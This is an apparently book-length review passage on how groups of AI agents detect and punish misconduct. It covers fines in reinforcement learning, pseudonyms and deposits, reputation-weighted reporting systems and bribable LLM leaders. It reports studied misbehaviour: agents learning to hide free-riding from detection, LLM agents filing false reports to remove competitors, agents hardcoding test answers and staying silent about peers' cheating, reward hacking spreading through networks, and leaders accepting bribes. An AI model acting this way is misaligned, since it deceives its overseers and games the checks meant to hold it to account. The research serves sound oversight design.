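Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, let agents add to each other's rewards:

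total reward = reward from the task + sum of incentives from the other agents.

Their agents could give only positive incentives, but a fine would be added to the recipient's total reward in the same way, as a negative number. After an episode, training adjusts the agent's parameters to make each action it took more or less likely, depending on the total reward that followed.

In the earlier public goods game, a lone free-rider earned 30 points instead of 25. If free-riders are fined 12.5 points half the time and contributors are never fined, free-riding averages 23.75 points, so training favours contributing. The agent has to try both actions many times to learn this, because in any one round it may escape the fine and earn 30.

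Training an agent under imperfect detection can also teach it to hide its misbehavior. If hiding lowers the chance of a fine from 50% to 20%, free-riding earns 27.5 points on average, again more than contributing. An operator therefore needs to test whether a trained agent has stopped misbehaving or has learned to avoid detection.

Agents also have to learn when to penalise or reward each other. This is hard because an agent that does so loses out immediately and benefits much later. Yang and colleagues illustrate this using a room with a lever and a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1 point and opens the door for its partner, who gains 10, so the best joint result is 9. One agent could reward the other for pulling the lever, but the other may need many episodes to learn from these rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning is based only on rewards within an episode, so it misses the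 later benefit of rewarding another agent.

Yang and colleagues' agents calculate how an incentive will change the recipient's next learning update, and how that change will affect the giver's own reward. Pairs of these agents came close to the best result. Ordinary learning agents without incentives failed, and those with an added option to reward each other succeeded only in some runs. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) reports that giving standard, independently trained agents the option to impose fines also often failed to produce cooperation, and proposes a method that guides them towards effective punishment.

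Once agents enforce a rule, others can learn it faster from punishment than from experience alone. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster and colleagues trained agents in a world with a poisonous berry whose effects were delayed. The agents learned to avoid the berry better when others punished them for eating it. The group's returns rose further when agents also punished each other for eating a harmless berry, because they got more practice at enforcing rules.

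In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents learn the rules themselves. Each agent sees every punishment in its group and trains a classifier, a model that predicts whether the others would disapprove of what the agent is looking at. The agent gets a bonus for punishing when the classifier predicts disapproval, and loses twice as much for punishing when the classifier doesn't.

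Vinitsky and colleagues tested this in a game where agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one, but every agent would rather eat than plant. Groups with the classifier agreed on a colour more often and earned more, even after subtracting the penalties they received. They punished about as often as other groups, so the improvement came from how they used punishment.

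However, some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred. Early on, agents had happened to plant blue and punish those that didn't, and the classifier reinforced the habit. In a second game, the group's returns rose and then fell unless the classifier stopped learning at some point. This may be because, once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and unlearns the rule.

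These agents started with no knowledge and learned in small game worlds, where a punishment directly affected their rewards. A language-model agent in ordinary use doesn't learn from a fine in this way unless its developer includes the fine in a later round of training.

### Agents that steer each other's training

If training rewards an agent for success, other agents can influence what it learns by helping or hindering it, even without imposing an explicit penalty. Suppose a coding agent reports security flaws in other agents' work, and they respond by reviewing its code slowly. It then finishes fewer tasks, earns less reward, and may learn to stop reporting flaws.

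Khoriaty and Riché named this possibility "social sanction gaming" in November 2026, in a conceptual argument that doesn't report an experiment. To do this on purpose, agents would have to expect their interactions to shape another agent's training, and want the result enough to accept the downsides of helping or hindering.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave an agent the ability to reward other agents directly, then paired it with an ordinary learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agent learned to exploit its partner by rewarding it for cooperating while defecting every time itself. Excluding these rewards, the pair's joint score was about −3, compared with −2 if both had cooperated. Language-model agents usually can't change each other's rewards directly, so they would have to influence each other through ordinary help and obstruction, which is slower and less precise.

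### Penalties that fall on the operator

An operator can respond to a penalty even if its agent can't. In Johnson's protocol, the more serious sanctions trigger a notice to the operator, who can pause the agent, fix it and put it back to work. The fix might be a change of instructions, a different model or closer supervision.

A penalty has to make it worthwhile for the operator to fix a flawed agent. Suppose a flaw makes an agent free-ride in the public goods game, and fixing it costs the operator 250 points. With the fines described above, free-riding earns each agent 1.25 points less per round than contributing. An operator that runs 100 such agents in separate groups recovers the cost in two rounds, but an operator with one agent needs 200. A fine just large enough to deter a self-interested agent may therefore be too small to get a flaw fixed, especially if the operator runs few agents.

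The group also has to know who the operator is. Blycha, Myint and colleagues point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified person or organisation. They warn that making operators strictly liable without such a system could discourage people from using agents at all, because operators would have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

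### Coming back under a new name

Penalties deter much less if an agent can return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who told false stories of illness in an online support group. After the members found her out, she joined other groups and did it again. An AI agent restarted under a new name still has its old faults, so easy renaming also makes it harder for a group to protect itself.

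In Friedman and Resnick's model, agents meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, it gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Every agent can see the record attached to each name.

If names are permanent, the group can punish an agent for cheating by having it cooperate in the next round while its partner cheats. The agent gains 1 point now (2 instead of 1) but loses 2 points in the next round (−1 instead of 1). It therefore gains nothing overall, on average, if it has at least an even chance of still being in the group for the next round. After the punishment round, the agent is back in good standing.

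If agents can change names at will, a cheat can escape a penalty by returning as a newcomer. The group can remove this advantage by treating newcomers as badly as cheats for a round, but honest newcomers then suffer too. Suppose a tenth of the agents are new and newcomers cooperate with each other. Then 18% of meetings pair a newcomer with an established agent. Each of these meetings produces a total of 1 point instead of 2, which lowers the average payoff per agent from 1 to 0.91.

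The group could instead trust newcomers until anyone cheats and then stop cooperating altogether, but a single mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that when agents can change names at will and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium in a large population does much better than distrusting newcomers.

### Deposits, entry fees and permanent names

When an agent can change its name, the most it can lose is

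value of its reputation + cost of a new name.

For example, if an established agent earns 2 credits more per job than a newcomer, and a newcomer needs ten jobs to become established, a good reputation is worth 20 credits. If a new name costs 3 credits, an agent fined 100 can abandon its old name and lose only 23. If the group catches half of all deviants and never punishes honest agents, the fine deters an established agent from any offence that gains it less than 11.5 credits. A newcomer risks only the 3 credits for a new name, so an offence is worthwhile for it if it gains more than 1.5.

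To deter a newcomer from gaining 5 credits, the group has to make it risk losing at least 10. The group could charge an entry fee, hold a deposit that it refunds to agents in good standing, or allow each agent only one name. The table shows what these options cost a newcomer with no reputation to lose.

| Arrangement | Caught, then returns | Caught on its last job | Honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
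| Free new names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entry fee of 10 | Another 10 | Nothing more | 10 |
| Deposit of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0, but 10 credits tied up |
| One permanent name | Cannot return | 0 | 0 |

An agent loses an entry fee however it behaves, so the fee deters only agents that want to come back. A deposit also deters an agent on its last job, including one that an operator starts for a single task, because the agent wants its money back. However, the group must be able to show misconduct before it keeps a deposit, and a false positive costs an honest agent the full amount.

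Friedman and Resnick note that a fee only transfers money from one party to another, whereas a slow registration process wastes everyone's time. But a fee keeps out participants that expect to gain little from joining, and a deposit can keep out operators with few credits to spare.

Friedman and Resnick propose a certificate that gives each person a single pseudonym in a given community without revealing who they are. For AI agents, this one-name limit would have to apply to operators, because an operator could otherwise get more names by creating more agents. An operator could also replace the model behind a name, making the old record a poor guide to the new agent.

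An operator with enough identities could also outvote the trusted agents in Johnson's protocol. The protocol gives each newcomer's vote very little weight, but a thousand newcomers together have a thousand times as much. Johnson suggests limiting how quickly operators can create identities and charging a registration fee. Requiring a deposit for each identity would also help, since 1,000 identities at 10 credits each would tie up 10,000 credits.

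### Warnings, suspension and readmission

Johnson's protocol starts with a warning, then limits activity, suspends privileges and finally imposes a ban. Starting with a mild penalty makes sense when checks are unreliable. Suppose each check flags a deviant 50% of the time and an honest agent 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. Over ten checks, a group that removes agents at their first flag removes almost every deviant, but also 65% of honest agents. If the group waits for a third flag, it removes 95% of deviants and only 7% of honest agents.

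In the deterrence condition, waiting to punish raises p − q, the gap between the chances of punishing a deviant and an honest agent, from 0.35 to 0.88. But it also lets a deviant get caught twice with little consequence. If new names are easy to get, the deviant can leave after the second flag and start again with a clean record.

Warnings also have no effect on an agent that won't remember them. Johnson's protocol therefore lets agents and operators look up an agent's status and the rules at any time. An operator could have its agent do this at the start of every task, so that the agent would at least see the warning.

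The protocol quarantines agents that seem to be malfunctioning. It gives their votes less weight and puts their contributions at the back of the review queue, but doesn't move them closer to a ban. Johnson suggests treating random errors as a sign of malfunction and consistent bias as a sign of hostile intent. A hostile agent could exploit this by making its errors look random, but quarantine has a time limit, after which the normal penalties apply. The simulation didn't test the effect of quarantine separately.

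An agent that has been repaired needs a way to regain trust. Johnson's reputation formula helps by letting old evidence fade. While an agent is inactive, its totals for good outcomes (a) and bad outcomes (b) shrink at the same rate, so its score stays the same but new evidence counts for more. For example, an agent with a = 10 and b = 30 has a score of 0.25. After 100 inactive rounds at the rate used in the simulation, a is about 3.7 and b about 11. Ten good outcomes then raise the score to 0.55, compared with 0.40 without fading. An agent that returns unrepaired is no more trusted than before it became inactive.

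Blycha and colleagues propose a similar path back for registered agents. An agent that committed a breach would have its permissions narrowed in proportion to the seriousness of the breach, and would regain its full standing once the problem was fixed. The researchers acknowledge that the effect of other agents' disapproval on an AI agent is unknown. Narrower permissions would protect the group even if disapproval had no effect.

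## What happens when deviants use the reporting system themselves?

Before a group can penalize an agent, someone has to notice what it did. In a large system, this is often another agent, which then files a report. But if reports lead to penalties, an agent can also file a false report to get a competitor punished. In the deterrence condition, these reports raise q, the chance of punishing an honest agent.

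In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied how language-model agents use and misuse a reporting system, and compared five rules for acting on reports.

### Three games with a reporting system

The agents play three games, usually for 15 rounds. In the marketing game, 16 to 64 agents each post an advertisement every round, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites. An agent's reward is the number of votes it gets. In the chatbot game, two agents answer the same request, and an agent earns a point if most of five simulated users prefer its answer. In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents decide how many fish to take from a shared lake, where the stock collapses if they take too many. Each game has rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's ban on deceptive advertising.

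Any agent can report another and give a reason. The only penalty is removal, after which an agent earns nothing for the rest of the game. The agents see who has been removed but never learn who reported whom.

Half of the agents in each group were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. In some runs, they fine-tuned the model Qwen3-Next-80B on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with the games or reporting. They trained the good agents on sound advice and secure code. In other runs, they changed only the prompt. The mildest prompt told bad agents to win at all costs, a stronger one hinted that they could use enforcement to remove competitors, and the most explicit one told them to use reports to do so. The good agents got a friendly prompt that asked them to report violations.

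### Reporting competitors to get rid of them

Under the simplest rule, any report removes its target. In the marketing and chatbot games, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the good agents, although nobody had trained or told them to. One wrote in its reasoning that "it's always good to eliminate competition". As a result, agents that followed the rules were removed nearly as fast as agents that broke them.

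The gain from removing a competitor can be tiny. If 16 marketing agents share 64 votes, each gets 4 on average, and removing one raises the average for the rest to about 4.27. With 64 agents, the average rises only from 1 to about 1.02. The bad agents filed false reports at about the same rate in small and large groups. This makes sense if any gain is reason enough to report when reporting has no downside, but Ye and Steinhardt note that the models may not be sophisticated enough to adjust to group size.

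In the fishery, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt explain that an agent competing for customers benefits from removing any rival, while a fisher benefits most from removing those that deplete the stock. The judge that labelled violations flagged similar shares of sampled agents in the fishery (55%) and the chatbot game (56%), so the difference in accuracy isn't due to the fishery having more offenders to report. But fishers also see each other's catches, which makes overfishing easy to report accurately, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this visibility from that of self-interest.

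In the marketing and chatbot games, the agents told to win at all costs filed only modestly more false reports than good agents. They came close to the fine-tuned agents' level only after they were given a hint about removing competitors. In the fishery, however, they reported so indiscriminately that most agents were gone within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern of false reports when they fine-tuned another model, GPT-OSS-120B. In early trials of the chatbot experiment, however, few agents had reported anything, so the researchers added a line asking every agent to think about how to improve its standing and whether its opponent had broken a rule. Pairing these questions may have suggested reporting as a way to climb the leaderboard. The researchers describe no such addition to the marketing game, where the bad agents also filed false reports.

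A false accusation can do harm even if it doesn't lead to a penalty. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines how agents damage correct work after someone wrongly blames them for a fault. In the paper's tests, the agent can't access the evidence that would clear it. It should ask for that evidence and leave the work alone, but it may accept the blame and change the work instead.

### Checking reports and removing false reporters

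One improvement is to check each report before acting on it. In Ye and Steinhardt's version, a language model called the verifier receives the rules, the reported agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. It outputs 0, 0.5 or 1, and only a 1 leads to removal. The verifier has only 0.6 billion parameters because a large model would cost too much to run on every report.

Under this rule, a false reporter loses nothing and can try again in the next round. If the verifier wrongly upholds 10% of false reports and its errors are independent, an agent that reports the same honest rival ten times has a 65% chance of getting that rival removed.

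The next rule removes the reporter whenever the verifier rejects its report. In the marketing game with 16 agents, the average agent gains about 0.27 votes per round if its report succeeds and loses 4 if it is rejected. A self-interested agent should therefore report only if it thinks the verifier is at least 94% likely to agree. This should discourage false reports, but also many honest ones, since a single mistake by the verifier can get an honest reporter removed.

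### Weighting reports by reputation

Honest agents make occasional mistakes, while an agent that abuses the system keeps filing false reports. The two remaining rules use this difference by giving each agent a reputation as a reporter:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f)

where v is the number of its reports that the verifier upheld and f the number that it rejected. Ye and Steinhardt set α to 2 and β to 1, so a new agent starts at 2/3, or about 0.67.

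When an agent files a report, the system adds that agent's reputation to the target's suspicion score. Once the score reaches 0.67, the verifier checks the target, removing it if there is a violation. The system then updates the reputation of every agent that contributed to the score and resets the score to zero. A new agent has enough reputation to trigger a check with one report, but an agent with a poor record doesn't.

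A deviant can get around this by mixing false reports with true ones, which the researchers call reputation laundering. To make this harder, they multiply the penalty for false reports by k, which they set to 3, and make each false report cost more than the last:

reputation = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f))

After one false report, a new agent's reputation falls to 2 / (3 + 3), or 0.33. After two, it falls to 2 / (3 + 9), or 0.17. The table compares this escalating rule with the plain one and with a rule that counts every false report three times.

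| Reports filed | Plain rule | Each false report counts three times | Escalating rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 false | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 5 valid, 10 false | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 90 valid, 10 false | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Under the plain rule, an agent can keep its reputation above 0.67 indefinitely as long as fewer than a third of its reports are false. If every false report counts three times, the limit is a seventh. Under the escalating rule, any constant share of false reports eventually pushes its reputation below 0.67. If an agent files 300 reports and its reputation must never fall below 0.67, it can include 100 false ones under the plain rule, 42 if each counts three times, and 9 under the escalating rule.

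An agent with a poor reputation can still trigger a check. As Ye and Steinhardt describe the rule, suspicion adds up over time, so an agent with a reputation of 0.17 could trigger one by reporting the same target four times. If the verifier rejects the accusation, the agent's reputation falls further.

The idea of giving reporters a reputation predates language-model agents. Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, designed a system for online markets in which regular customers benefit from being known as honest reporters. They derived an upper limit on the share of false reports, but assumed that customers act rationally. Ye and Steinhardt's limits on laundering don't need that assumption, but they apply to an agent acting alone, not to agents that coordinate their reports.

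### How the five rules compared

To compare the rules, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the share of violators that each rule had removed by each round against the share of compliant agents it had removed. They divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give over the same range of compliant agents removed. Random removal therefore scores 1, and a rule that removes violators at three times the rate of compliant agents throughout scores 3.

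| Game and bad agents | Remove on any report | Check first | Remove false reporters | Reputation | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
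| Chatbot, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
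| Fishery, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

The escalating rule came first in four settings, second in seven and third in one, and never scored below 1.77. The rule of removing false reporters came first in five settings, all with bad agents prompted to misuse the system. Those agents file so many false reports that the rule removes violators quickly. But it also had the lowest score in the table, 0.72, which means it removed compliant agents faster than violators. Ye and Steinhardt attribute its errors to mistakes by good agents and the verifier. They recommend the escalating rule for operators who don't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

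In eight of the twelve settings, the escalating rule also used less of the verifier's time than checking every report. Across all twelve, it used between 63% and 171% as much time.

Small differences between scores mean little. Ye and Steinhardt averaged results over eight random seeds. When they tested the escalating rule again with four, its score with fine-tuned marketing agents was 3.40 instead of 2.76, a larger difference than its lead over the plain reputation rule in the same setting. In the chatbot game with agents told to win, the score was 3.13 with k at 3 and 6.61 with k at 5, which the researchers attributed to chance. The escalating rule beat the plain one in ten of twelve settings, and that overall pattern is better evidence than any single result.

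The measure also leaves out what share of violators a rule removes. A rule that removes 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents can score the same as one that removes 3% and 1%. Because the marketing rules cover only advertising, an agent that posts honest advertisements but files false reports probably counts as compliant. Removing it would then count as a mistake, which may make the rule that removes false reporters look worse than it is.

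### When the verifier or the judge is wrong

Four of the five rules depend on the verifier, since reputation only affects which reports the verifier checks. A deviant could write posts that look harmless to a small model, or give a persuasive reason for a false report. Ye and Steinhardt did not test attacks of this kind. If one worked, the verifier would uphold the deviant's false reports and reject honest agents' true ones, so the deviant would gain reputation and honest agents would lose it. Under the escalating rule, an honest agent needs six upheld reports to recover from one that was wrongly rejected, and 18 to recover from two. A panel of agents could replace the verifier, but deviants might take control of it.

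The labels used to score the rules also came from a language model, GPT-5-mini. Ye and Steinhardt compared its verdicts with a stronger model's, and the two agreed on 81 to 89% of agents. GPT-5-mini missed between a fifth and a quarter of the agents that the stronger model flagged, so the researchers call their violation rates conservative.

However, those misses inflate the count of false reports, because an accurate report against an offender that the judge missed counts as false. Of the sampled agents that GPT-5-mini cleared, the stronger model flagged 13% in the marketing game, 28% in the chatbot game and 37% in the fishery, so some of the "false" reports were probably true. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap between good and bad agents, particularly since only bad agents wrote openly about using reports to eliminate competitors.

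Sorting agents into violators and compliant agents is also crude, because a single violation in 15 rounds makes an agent a violator. Removing an agent for one careless claim therefore counts as a success, even though the operators of a real platform might prefer to send a warning.

### Tolerating honest mistakes

Under the escalating rule, any agent that keeps making mistakes eventually loses trust, even an honest one. Trust in an agent whose reports are right 90% of the time falls to the 0.67 threshold after 20 reports and to 0.36 after 100. This matters little in a game of 15 rounds, but a system that runs for months would eventually ignore its most active honest reporters. Giving old evidence less weight over time, as Johnson's reputation formula does, would help.

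Another option is to set a normal error rate and penalize only what exceeds it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, do this for sellers in a simulated online market, where AI agents invent product features and the platform sees only customers' complaints. A seller's reputation falls by

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of customers who complain, τ the share the platform tolerates, r the seller's reputation and c the basic severity. The factor λ makes penalties heavier for trusted sellers, because their customers are less likely to notice and report a lie. With τ at 7.5%, a seller with 5% complaints loses nothing, while one with 20% pays for the excess 12.5 percentage points.

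Honest sellers kept all of their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under a standard reputation formula and 91% under a penalty proportional to complaints. A seller that calculated perfectly could lie just enough to stay within the tolerance, but language models told to try this lied far too much and lost their reputations.

The mistaken complaints in this market came from confused customers, not from rivals. A coalition that files enough false complaints could push an honest seller over the limit, and Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants for future work. Estimating τ from complaint rates also assumes that nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

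### Letting each agent decide whom to believe

A false report does less damage if it can't get anyone removed. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had agents play a game in which one agent can give up some of its own payoff so that another gains more. The recipient then posts a public comment about the donor. No pair meets twice, so agents must rely on these comments and their own experience to decide whether to help a stranger.

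In one experiment, two colluding attackers never helped anyone, praised each other and criticised honest agents. With most of the models tested, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers. The honest agents compared the comments with their own experience, discounted the false criticism and stopped helping the attackers.

This is encouraging, but two attackers are easier to handle than the groups in Ye and Steinhardt's games, where half the agents were bad. Each agent also needs some experience of its own to compare with the comments. The written comments seem to matter, because several models cooperated less when Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a simple positive or negative signal.

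### When honest agents stay silent

All these rules depend on honest agents reporting what they see. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested whether agents do this, using coding tasks that no honest solution could pass because one test contradicted the instructions. In 140 teams of three agents, a scripted teammate announced in the team chat that it had cheated by writing the expected answer into its code. Only about 30% of agents mentioned this in their final reports.

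The two Claude models reported the cheat in 87 to 97% of cases, and the other five models in 0 to 20%. Telling agents that an auditor would read the chat did not reliably change the reporting rate (31% compared with 29%). Agents failed to report for several reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the message, so it had nothing to report. Many agents had also cheated, while the Claude models never did. And nobody had asked the agents to report on each other, whereas Ye and Steinhardt did ask theirs.

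None of these agents faced a penalty for a mistaken report. A rule that removes agents for false reports adds such a penalty, and would presumably make agents even less willing to report. Reporting would also become riskier if agents could find out who had accused them and retaliate.

Misconduct spreads further when honest agents stay silent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) placed one cheating agent in networks of 256 agents that could see their neighbours' code. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest agents planted in the network said nothing, compared with 12% if they posted warnings that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. A warning like this doesn't need to accuse anyone, so a mistaken one can't get an honest agent removed.

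Warnings have to come early. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the record showed only that a teammate had cheated, but 82% did when it also showed that the system had accepted the cheat.

Ye and Steinhardt suggest requiring each agent to review a randomly chosen peer every few rounds. This would produce evidence even when nobody volunteers it, and a deviant couldn't choose its target. They also suggest small rewards for accurate reports. But in the chatbot game, some bad agents sent their opponents misleading advice to draw them into weak or rule-breaking answers. Rewarding accurate reports would give agents another reason to do this, because they could provoke a violation and then report it.

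## Who should hold the power to punish?

Reporting a deviant has no effect until someone or something acts on the report. In Ye and Steinhardt's games, a program applied fixed rules and removed the reported agent. Other groups let one or more agents or people decide, and deviants can then try to win over those deciders or take their place. The table compares six ways of assigning this power.

| Who punishes | Who sees the evidence | Who pays | How deviants can capture it |
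|---|---|---|---|
| Each peer alone | Each peer, but only what it happens to observe | The peer that punishes | Threaten peers or retaliate against them |
| A permanent leader | The leader | The leader, or the group through a budget | Bribe the leader |
| An elected manager | The manager, and voters if the rules disclose it | The manager, or the group through a budget | Trade favours for votes |
| A jury | The jurors in that case | The jurors, in time | Win a majority of the seats |
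| A police group | The police | The group, which loses the work those agents would have done | Join the police or influence who appoints them |
| An outside authority, such as the operator | The authority, through logs and reports | The operator | Send false reports or hide evidence |

A peer that punishes alone bears the burden of something that benefits everyone, and in the experiments with peer punishment, agents often fined the wrong members. Blycha and colleagues propose dividing the job among all the agents that deal with the offender, each of which restricts what it lets the offender do once a breach has been verified. They compare this to a hunting band in which any member, however low in status, could sanction an accomplished hunter named Cephu in everyday dealings. A deviant gains little by bribing one of so many punishers, so it would do better to corrupt whoever verifies breaches.

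### A leader that members can pay

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games to test what happens when members can pay the agent that sets their fines. Each game had 15 rounds and five players, one of whom was the leader throughout. All five ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each player received 10 points per round to keep or contribute, and the marginal per-capita return was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The leader saw every contribution and could fine members up to a limit. In half of the games, that limit was three times as high. The leader spent no points on fines, the fined points left the game, and nobody could fine the leader.

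Every player was prompted to maximise its own earnings, and self-interested leaders had no other goal. Leaders with two goals also had to maximise the group's combined earnings, and group-first leaders had to put the group's earnings ahead of their own when the two conflicted.

In some games, the leader could only fine. In others, members could also offer points to the leader or to each other, with a private note attached. In the remaining games, a scripted adversary replaced one member, contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. The researchers ran each version with and without disclosure. With disclosure, everyone saw past contributions, offers to the leader, the leader's responses and the fines.

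Muthukrishna and colleagues designed the original bribery game for people, and in their version a leader who accepted a payment could not punish the payer. Baltaji and Varshney dropped this rule. A leader in their version could take the money and still impose a fine, so any leniency was the leader's own choice.

Luna leaders were more lenient toward free-riders that had offered payment. Without disclosure or an adversary, self-interested leaders fined members that contributed nothing an average of 1.8 points if the members had offered payment and 7.7 if they had not. The corresponding averages were 0.4 and 2.1 for leaders with two goals, and 0.7 and 2.3 for group-first leaders.

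A member who keeps all 10 points instead of contributing them gains 7, 5 or 3 points, depending on the return, or 5 on average. A fine of 7.7 points cancels that gain. A member who paid a one-point bribe and a fine of 1.8 lost only 2.8 points, so bribery made free-riding profitable again. Under the other two kinds of leader, free-riding was profitable even without a bribe, because the fine was about 2 points, less than the smallest possible gain.

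Trading leniency for bribes was a bad deal even for a self-interested leader. A member that contributes all 10 points earns the leader between 3 and 7 points through the pool, far more than a one-point bribe. When Luna leaders declined a bribe, the member contributed between 1.2 and 2.9 more points in the next round. When a free-rider paid a bribe and escaped a fine, it did the same again in at least three-quarters of cases.

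Members chose when to make offers, so those that paid may have differed from the rest in other ways. But the difference in fines appeared at every level of contribution and remained when a script made the same offer every round.

The table shows what the whole group earned per round. A group earns 50 points if nobody contributes and nobody pays a fine, and an average of 125 across the three returns if everyone contributes everything.

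| Model and leader | Fines only | Fines only, disclosed | Payments allowed | Payments allowed, disclosed | Adversary | Adversary, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, self-interested | 92.5 | 98.4 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 72.2 | 61.2 |
| Luna, two goals | 84.8 | 88.6 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 66.7 | 58.5 |
| Luna, group-first | 97.2 | 98.3 | 91.8 | 90.0 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Haiku, self-interested | 83.3 | 81.8 | 73.7 | 76.5 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
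| Haiku, two goals | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 60.2 | 56.5 |
| Haiku, group-first | 65.6 | 70.0 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 56.2 |

Allowing payments lowered earnings in every Luna group. Bribery probably explains only part of this drop. When nothing was disclosed, Luna members offered the leader about 0.05 points per round or less in the games with an adversary. Lighter fines for so few payers can hardly explain a 16% fall in contributions under self-interested leaders. The same rule change also let members pay each other, and payments came out of the same 10 points as contributions.

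When the researchers allowed payments to the leader, self-interested Haiku leaders raised fines by 26% and contributions fell by 16%, even though members almost never offered a payment and leaders generally gave no discount to those that did. After the adversary joined, fines rose by 64% and 45% under two of the three kinds of leader. The adversary was a script, so fines could not change its behaviour. Without disclosure, no other member saw those fines, so they only destroyed points.

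A Haiku leader instructed to put the group first did worst of all when it could only issue fines. Its group earned 65.6 points per round, compared with 83.3 under a self-interested leader, and members contributed 2.1 points instead of 6.2. The leader may have avoided fines because each one reduces the group's earnings in the current round, even though fines could raise contributions later. This may also be why group-first Haiku groups lost so little to the adversary when nothing was disclosed, since their members were contributing only about 2 points each and had little to lose.

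### Why disclosure made the adversary more damaging

An adversary that contributes nothing lowers the group's earnings even if nobody reacts to it. At a return of 0.5, for example, each contributed point becomes 2.5 points for the group, so replacing a member that used to give 6 points with such an adversary lowers the group's earnings by 9 points. Baltaji and Varshney subtracted this expected loss from the actual loss to measure how much came from the other members' reactions and from fines.

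Disclosure increased this extra damage for both models and all three kinds of leader. With self-interested leaders, the damage rose from 2.3% to 12.1% of earnings for Luna and from 6.7% to 13.7% for Haiku.

Without disclosure, a member can work out the total contribution from its own payoff, but not who gave what. With disclosure, it sees one player, the adversary, contribute nothing in every round, offer the leader a single point and, in Luna groups, usually receive a small fine. Under self-interested Luna leaders, ordinary members contributed 3.2 points on average with disclosure, compared with 6.3 without it, and their offers to the leader rose ninefold, though from a very low level. They seem to have learned from the adversary that free-riding usually drew only a small fine.

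This can't explain why members of Haiku groups contributed less with disclosure, because they didn't take up bribery. They contributed 4.3 points instead of 5.2 under self-interested leaders, and 1.4 instead of 2.2 under group-first leaders. Seeing another player give nothing may have been enough to lower contributions, even when the leader punished that player.

A member might give less because another player gives nothing, because it has learned that bribes work, or because it no longer trusts the leader. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because disclosure revealed contributions, bribes and fines all at once. The adversary also both free-rode and paid bribes, and no game had a scripted free-rider that never bribed. Adding one, and publishing only some of the information in each game, would help separate the explanations.

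Although disclosure was harmful in some settings, Luna groups earned slightly more with it under all three kinds of leader when members could not make payments. Baltaji and Varshney also cite a study by Paglieri and colleagues of AI research agents, in which shared channels spread cheating but also helped honest agents detect fraud and organise against it. In the bribery games, members that saw the leader take a bribe could not fine or replace the leader, so the easiest responses were to give less or to offer a bribe themselves.

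### Elected managers

Elections let members replace a bad leader. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a public goods game with five agents and 20 rounds. The agents ran on six models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and each contributed token returned 0.32 tokens to every agent.

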